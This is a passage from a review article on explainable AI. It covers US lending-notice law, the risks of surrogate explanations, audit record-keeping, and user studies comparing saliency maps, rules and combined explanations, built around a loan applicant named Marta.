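In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific principal reasons for a refusal, or to tell applicants how to get them. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach the required score isn't enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how each one counted against the applicant.

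A ranked list of features suits this requirement better than it suits the European ones. The commentary accepts one method that compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, then lists the factors where the applicant falls furthest below it. For a scorecard that adds up points, exact SHAP scores equal these differences if the features are independent. When features interact, as in Marta's tree, the two no longer match, and the lender should check that changing each listed feature can affect the decision. An accurate notice for Marta would have to list her age, which could expose a second problem because the Act restricts the use of age in lending.

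The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that these duties also apply to complex algorithms. It withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should confirm the status of each circular before citing it. The duties come from the Act and the regulation and do not depend on the circulars.

None of these laws names a method of explanation, so the following table is an interpretation of their wording, not a list of approved solutions.

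| Demand | Closest explanation | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: which data the company used, and how | A short rule, with the nearest change the applicant could make | Evidence that both hold for the real model |
| AI Act, Article 86: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | A record of the process, with the main reasons | An account of what the employee did with the system's output |
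| US notice: specific principal reasons | A ranked feature attribution | A check that each listed feature affected this decision |

### Giving a reason that the model did not use

The demand for reasons "actually applied" makes surrogates legally risky. Suppose the bank's real model also uses postcodes, which the surrogate tree leaves out. The model might refuse Marta mainly because of where she lives, while the tree refuses her because of her income and age. Since both refuse her, the bank would count her case as a success when measuring how well the tree imitates the model. But a letter based on the tree would give her the wrong reasons, and their brevity and precision would make them more convincing.

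To catch this, the bank has to run the real model on altered versions of Marta's application. It could change her postcode but keep her income and age the same. If the model then approves the loan, the rule "income under €40,000 and age over 60" doesn't guarantee a refusal, and the letter omits a factor that matters. The bank could also raise her income to €40,000 and see whether the decision changes as the tree predicts. A SHAP analysis of the real model could help find the missing factor, since a large score for postcode would give the bank a reason to test it.

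To get a guarantee rather than a few successful tests, the bank needs a model small enough to read, or one that an automated reasoner can check for every possible input.

### Keeping records for an audit

A regulator or court may ask about a refusal long after the bank has replaced the model. Stan and colleagues advise organisations to log at least the path of rules behind a decision, reports of any constraints it violated, and links to the versions involved. They also warn of surrogate drift, which occurs when a surrogate no longer matches the model it is supposed to explain. For Marta's refusal, a useful record would contain:

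- her data, the model's version and output, and the name of the employee who made or approved the decision
- the rule in her letter and the version of the tree it came from
- if the tree was a surrogate, its agreement with the model and the results of running the model on the suggested alternatives
- the conditions and answers of each query
- the SHAP scores, the software settings and the group of applicants used for comparison.

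The choice of comparison group can change the order of the reasons. If only half of the other applicants were 60 or younger, instead of four in five, Marta's scores would be −0.42 for income and −0.29 for age. Income would then come first, although neither her application nor the tree had changed. Without a record of the group, nobody could reproduce the order in her letter.

The thresholds in a model can change when it is retrained. State and colleagues imitated this by training two decision trees on different halves of the Adult Income dataset. For one person, the capital gain needed to change the prediction rose from just over $5,095 to just over $5,119. Someone who had followed the first answer exactly would have fallen short under the second tree. A bank that suggests a change should therefore state how long the suggestion holds, or at least which version of the model it describes.

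The bank may want to keep some of this record secret. Under the European ruling, it must then give the information it considers protected to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't ban all access to trade secrets.

In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert also wanted the customer to be able to check what the company told her. The expert asked for the customer's data, the formula, the values assigned to her, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Such a list could expose an invented reason. If the bank had told Marta that everyone over 60 with an income under €40,000 is refused, a single approval of such an applicant under the same version of the model would disprove this.

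## Experiments with people given heat maps, rules or both

Marta's bank could test its refusal letters on people before sending them, but it would have to decide what counts as success. It could ask applicants whether a letter is clear and whether they trust it. It could test whether they can predict which other applications the model would refuse. Or it could measure whether a loan officer who reads the explanation makes better decisions, following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

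An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) cites findings that saliency maps often increased people's trust in a model without improving their work with it. Ye and Johnson's experiment with auditors measured only the first, and NEURON's ratings, which came from a language model, measured none of them.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) measures the second outcome with forward simulation, in which people predict what a model will do. According to the paper, evidence on whether explanations help users is mixed, and researchers rely more on computed measures than on user studies. Computed measures are a poor substitute for user studies because, according to Müller, their results typically differ from those obtained with people.

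### What heat maps help people do

Müller reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps that measured people's performance, not just their opinions. In 47 of them, some participants worked without an explanation, as a comparison. Of these, 26 found that saliency maps improved performance, 14 found that they worsened it and 33 found no effect. These counts add up to more than 47 because one study can have several conditions.

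These counts are only a rough guide. The review counted a benefit in one condition the same as a benefit in all conditions and set no minimum standard of quality, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis. Still, much of the variation makes sense when the studies are sorted by task.

| Task | Effect of saliency maps, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model relies on a misleading cue | Usually helped |
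| Predict a model that correctly tells two similar kinds of leaf apart | Helped |
| Predict which of two similar fox species a model will choose when it often confuses them | Did not help |
| Classify everyday objects | Did not help |
| Classify medical or sonar images, as an expert | Usually did not help |
| Learn to tell similar categories apart, with maps as feedback during training | Helped in a later test without maps |

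A heat map shows which parts of an image a model relied on, which is useful if the location reveals the fault. Ribeiro and colleagues' test with wolves in the snow is an example, although the same students answered before and after seeing the explanations, so some may have noticed the snow just by looking again. The foxes are like the grey cube in CLEVR-Hans because the model relies on the animal whether its answer is right or wrong, so the maps for both cases are almost identical.

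In two studies by Adebayo and colleagues, people with saliency maps were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale, but they didn't fully reject it. The maps helped when the model relied on a misleading background, but not when some of its weights had been reset, as in the randomisation check. In such cases, people tended to ignore the maps and judge the model by its labels.

The task also affects when the maps help. They mostly helped people judge the model when its prediction was wrong, but helped people judge the image only when the prediction was right. This is a serious problem for doctors, who don't know in advance which predictions are right. In one medical study that Müller describes, maps improved diagnosis when the disease was present but led doctors to find disease in images that showed none.

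### When uninformative maps do just as well

In several of the studies Müller reviewed, the quality of the maps made little difference. People who estimated the ages of faces, for example, were as accurate with distorted maps as with normal ones, although a distorted map should help less if maps help because of what they show. In a few studies, people with saliency maps outperformed the AI working alone, but people with no maps, or with deliberately uninformative ones, sometimes improved by a similar amount, so the maps' content can't explain those gains.

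Good heat maps can even do harm. In one study, people who saw well-placed, easily interpreted maps tended to agree with the model whether or not it was correct.

The content of an explanation matters when the task is about the model. In one study, people tried to predict a model's answers. Those given maps of whatever stood out in the image, computed without the model, did worse than those given no explanation. People given real saliency maps did better than both groups.

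Rahimi and Jain (2022) ran a similar test with text in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*. They gave 56 people ten product and restaurant reviews that a language model had classified as positive or negative. Each review had five highlighted words. In half the reviews these were the words with the highest gradient scores, and in the other half they were chosen at random from the remaining words. Participants had to say whether the highlighted words strongly suggested the model's classification.

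On average, participants accepted 4.02 of the five real explanations (about 80%) and rejected only 2.41 of the five random ones, which means they accepted about 52% of the random ones. Rahimi and Jain suspect that participants thought up improbable links between the random words and the classification.

Some participants may also have judged the classification rather than the highlighted words. The model is about 95% accurate on a standard test, so someone who read the whole review would usually agree with it whatever words were highlighted. A group that saw the reviews without highlights would have shown how often that happened. The 28-point gap shows that participants paid some attention to the highlighted words, but people can accept an explanation without being able to predict what the model will do.

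### Adding "what" to "where"

Some researchers have tried to show what the model responded to as well as where. Müller lists six publications that combined maps with information about concepts, in one of three forms:

- similar images from the dataset
- a generated picture of the concept, merged into the image
- a score for each concept present in the image.

In all six, people did better with the combination than with a standard map. This is the strongest experimental support for combining explanations, but the comparison was with maps alone, so it doesn't show that the map helped once people knew the concept. Example images and prototypes alone often beat saliency maps, so the concepts may account for most of the gain. To find out, researchers would need another group that saw only the concepts.

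The other gap is that Müller excluded studies of rule-based explanations. Most of the added information was pictures. Scores for named concepts come closest to a symbolic explanation, but they don't include a condition or show how the concepts lead to the answer.

### Rules that helped and rules that harmed

Rules can show how the steps fit together, but people have to be able to follow them. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tested this with the Island Game, a version of noughts and crosses disguised to keep participants from relying on what they knew about the original. The board has three islands with three territories each, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

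A program used inductive logic programming to learn rules for winning. The rules refer to pairs, which are two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is free. The researchers recruited 90 people online and analysed the results of the 58 whose scores before training were close to average. These 58 were in two groups of 29. Both groups practised on nine positions and learned which moves were correct, and one group also saw the program's rules, in words and marked on the board. Everyone answered 15 questions before training and 15 after it, all without explanations.

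| Position | The rule, in short | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | No clear difference |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent with none | The explained group did better (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, so that the opponent has to block it, and then have a two-move win available | The explained group's score fell after training (p = 0.005) |

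All three rules are correct, so the harm didn't come from false information. Ai and colleagues propose that a rule helps only if it takes less mental work than solving the problem directly and is simple enough to learn. The one-move rule doesn't meet the first condition.

For the second condition, they treat the learner as someone searching through possible rules. If a theory has n clauses, each built from one of m templates with at most j conditions, and there are p basic predicates to choose from, the number of possibilities is

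mⁿ · p^((1+j)n).

In the Island Game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so the formula gives 32ⁿ possibilities for n clauses. There are 1,024 for two clauses, about a million for four, and about 34 billion for the seven clauses of the three-move rule. Participants who try to learn that rule may remember only part of it and apply that part wrongly.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish where the limit lies. Ai and colleagues set it at two clauses for the online participants and four for a group of students, based on how much of the strategy people could describe in the same study, so testing it requires new games and new participants. The evidence of harm is firmer than the evidence of benefit. After multiplying each p-value by three to correct for the three kinds of position, the harm remains significant (p = 0.015), but the benefit does not (p = 0.084).

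Earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, and the student group in the Island Game had only 13 members. The group given explanations saw words and markings together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

One remedy is to teach a long rule in parts. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), Ai, Langer and colleagues found that people understood concepts better when they learned them in order of increasing complexity. For some pairs of tasks, explaining the first also improved their understanding of the second.

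### Simplifying a symbolic explanation

Another remedy is to shorten the rule. In the experiment by Saribatur and colleagues mentioned earlier, people learned to classify invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new specimens without them. The researchers produced the explanations from a logic program and simplified them in two ways:

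- Removal deletes a condition that is the same in every case. If all the flowers have spiky leaves, the explanation doesn't mention spikes.
- Clustering merges values that lead to the same result. If flowers in water and flowers in mud both count as needing water, the explanation says "water or mud".

Saribatur and colleagues report 99 participants, although the four groups they list add up to 97. Nineteen people saw the full explanations, 19 saw clustered ones, 15 saw explanations with details removed, and 44 saw explanations simplified in both ways.

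| Explanation | Accuracy, compared with the full version | Answer time, compared with the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered | Higher (p = 0.009) | No significant difference |
| Details removed | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both | Higher (p = 0.016) | Shorter (p = 0.018) |

Their claim that removal saves effort depends on the group that had both clustering and removal, which was also faster than the group with clustering alone (p = 0.017). Removal seems to save time once an explanation is clustered, but the results from the small group with removal alone don't show that it saves time by itself.

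Part of the gain from clustering could come from the extra information it gives people, rather than from simplicity. Someone who reads that a flower qualifies because it grows in "water or mud" learns that mud is enough, and can use that when a flower in mud appears in the test. They couldn't learn this from an explanation that mentioned only water.

The removed details are irrelevant only to the specimens in the study. The original program requires spikes, so the shortened explanation would give the wrong answer for a new flower with smooth leaves. A bank would take the same risk if it left out a condition because every current applicant met it.

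Clustering made people more accurate, but they didn't rate the simplified explanations as more useful or feel significantly more confident, so a survey of their opinions alone wouldn't have shown the improvement.

*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes Trepan Reloaded, a method by Confalonieri and colleagues that uses background knowledge, in the form of an ontology, to build a surrogate decision tree that explains a neural network. In their user study, people understood explanations better when the structure resembled their own understanding of the data.

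This combines post-hoc and symbolic methods, and it concerns whether people understand an explanation, not just whether they like it. But if the ontology makes the tree favour familiar concepts that the network doesn't use, readers may understand the tree well and still wrongly predict what the network will do.

### Predicting a model from its rules

In the Island Game, the program's moves were the best ones, so predicting them was the same as playing well. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports an experiment that measured prediction directly, in which 231 people used a decision tree, a short program or a text description to try to predict what an artificial agent would do. Compared with the text, the tree raised scores by about 2.5 points and the program by about 1.4. Both differences were statistically significant.

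People with more computer science experience preferred trees and programs more strongly, while others may find them off-putting. In the interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, one participant called the decision tree "the most logical one", but another said it would be hard to explain to family. A third wanted the tree to mark the branch that applied to their own house, which would be a small step towards combining a general rule with an explanation of a single case.

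### Attributions and rules on the same task

Few experiments have tested attributions and rules side by side. Stan and colleagues found few human-subject studies and recommend user studies or tests with auditors for high-stakes systems. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 58 studies that showed people feature importance, including 36 that showed nothing else, and only ten that used rules.

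*LIMEtree* (2020) reports a pilot study in which eight people saw both LIME explanations and a surrogate tree, in random order, for images divided into three parts, such as a cat, a dog and a ball. Each person therefore served as their own comparison. The researchers call the results for the tree promising, but eight people are too few for a firm conclusion, and six of them had a background in machine learning.

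In a much larger experiment, reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on eight loan applications each. The experiment compared six conditions: no AI, an AI prediction without an explanation, and a prediction with an explanation based on features, rules, similar examples or counterfactuals. The counterfactuals showed what would have changed the prediction, like the nearest alternative in Marta's case.

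Feature-based explanations did not make people more accurate than the other conditions did. Counterfactuals raised overall accuracy, although people found them harder to understand. A heat map can appeal to people without helping them, and both results are reasons not to judge explanations by how clear they seem.

The counterfactuals also made people rely more on the AI when it was right, which could explain the gain even if their understanding did not improve. Suppose a model is right about six of eight loans and an officer working alone is right about five. An officer who always agreed with the model would get six right and repeat both of its mistakes. To show that an explanation improves judgment, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the model is wrong.

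Cau and Spano describe an earlier stock-trading experiment that Cau worked on. When the AI was confident but wrong, people followed it more often if they saw similar examples than if they saw features or rules. Nobody in either experiment saw features and rules together. Cau and Spano suggest combining several kinds of explanation because each has different weaknesses. Their results give a reason to try this but don't test it.

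### Showing people both at once

Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, built a display that combines rules with feature attributions to explain a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Each row is a feature, and each column is a range of values. Colours show the average attribution from LIME or one of two versions of SHAP, and the size of a square shows how many of the forest's rules use that range.

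On a German credit dataset, all three attribution methods gave the same direction for the feature for other instalment plans, but the rules pointed the opposite way. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues advise caution about that feature. Neither explanation is necessarily wrong, because the squares show the number of rules, regardless of how many people those rules affect. A condition deep in a tree can appear in many rules but rarely change a prediction. A user who doesn't know this could mistake a difference in what the two explanations measure for a fault in the model.

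Two visualisation experts and one meteorologist tried the display on weather data in individual interviews. All three agreed that it showed which features drove the predictions and would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The meteorologist, who knew less about explanation methods, found it harder to connect the rules with the attributions.

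These answers are encouraging evidence that experts like the combination, but they don't show that it improves understanding or prevents misplaced trust. The interviews had no comparison condition and didn't test whether the experts would reject a wrong prediction. The meteorologist's difficulty also suggests that two explanations can be harder to use, because people have to understand both and work out how they relate. The Island Game shows that even one correct explanation can be too much.

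The experiments support combining explanations most strongly for helping people predict a model's behavior and find its faults. Five of the six publications that added concepts to saliency maps tested people on tasks of this kind, and the sixth had people sort pictures of birds as the AI did. This evidence supports adding concepts or examples to saliency maps, but not adding rules to attributions. None of these experiments compares how well people make decisions on the same task when given rules, attributions or both.

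Marta's bank could run that comparison with its loan officers. It would randomly assign them to five groups, which would see the model's prediction alone, with SHAP scores, with a rule, with both, or with the rule and shuffled scores. The shuffled scores would test whether the real ones add anything or just make the explanation look more thorough. The officers would review past applications with known outcomes, including enough of the model's mistakes to measure how often each group correctly overrules it. They would also predict the model's decisions on new applications and rate the explanations, so that the bank could check whether the version they liked best was the one that helped them.
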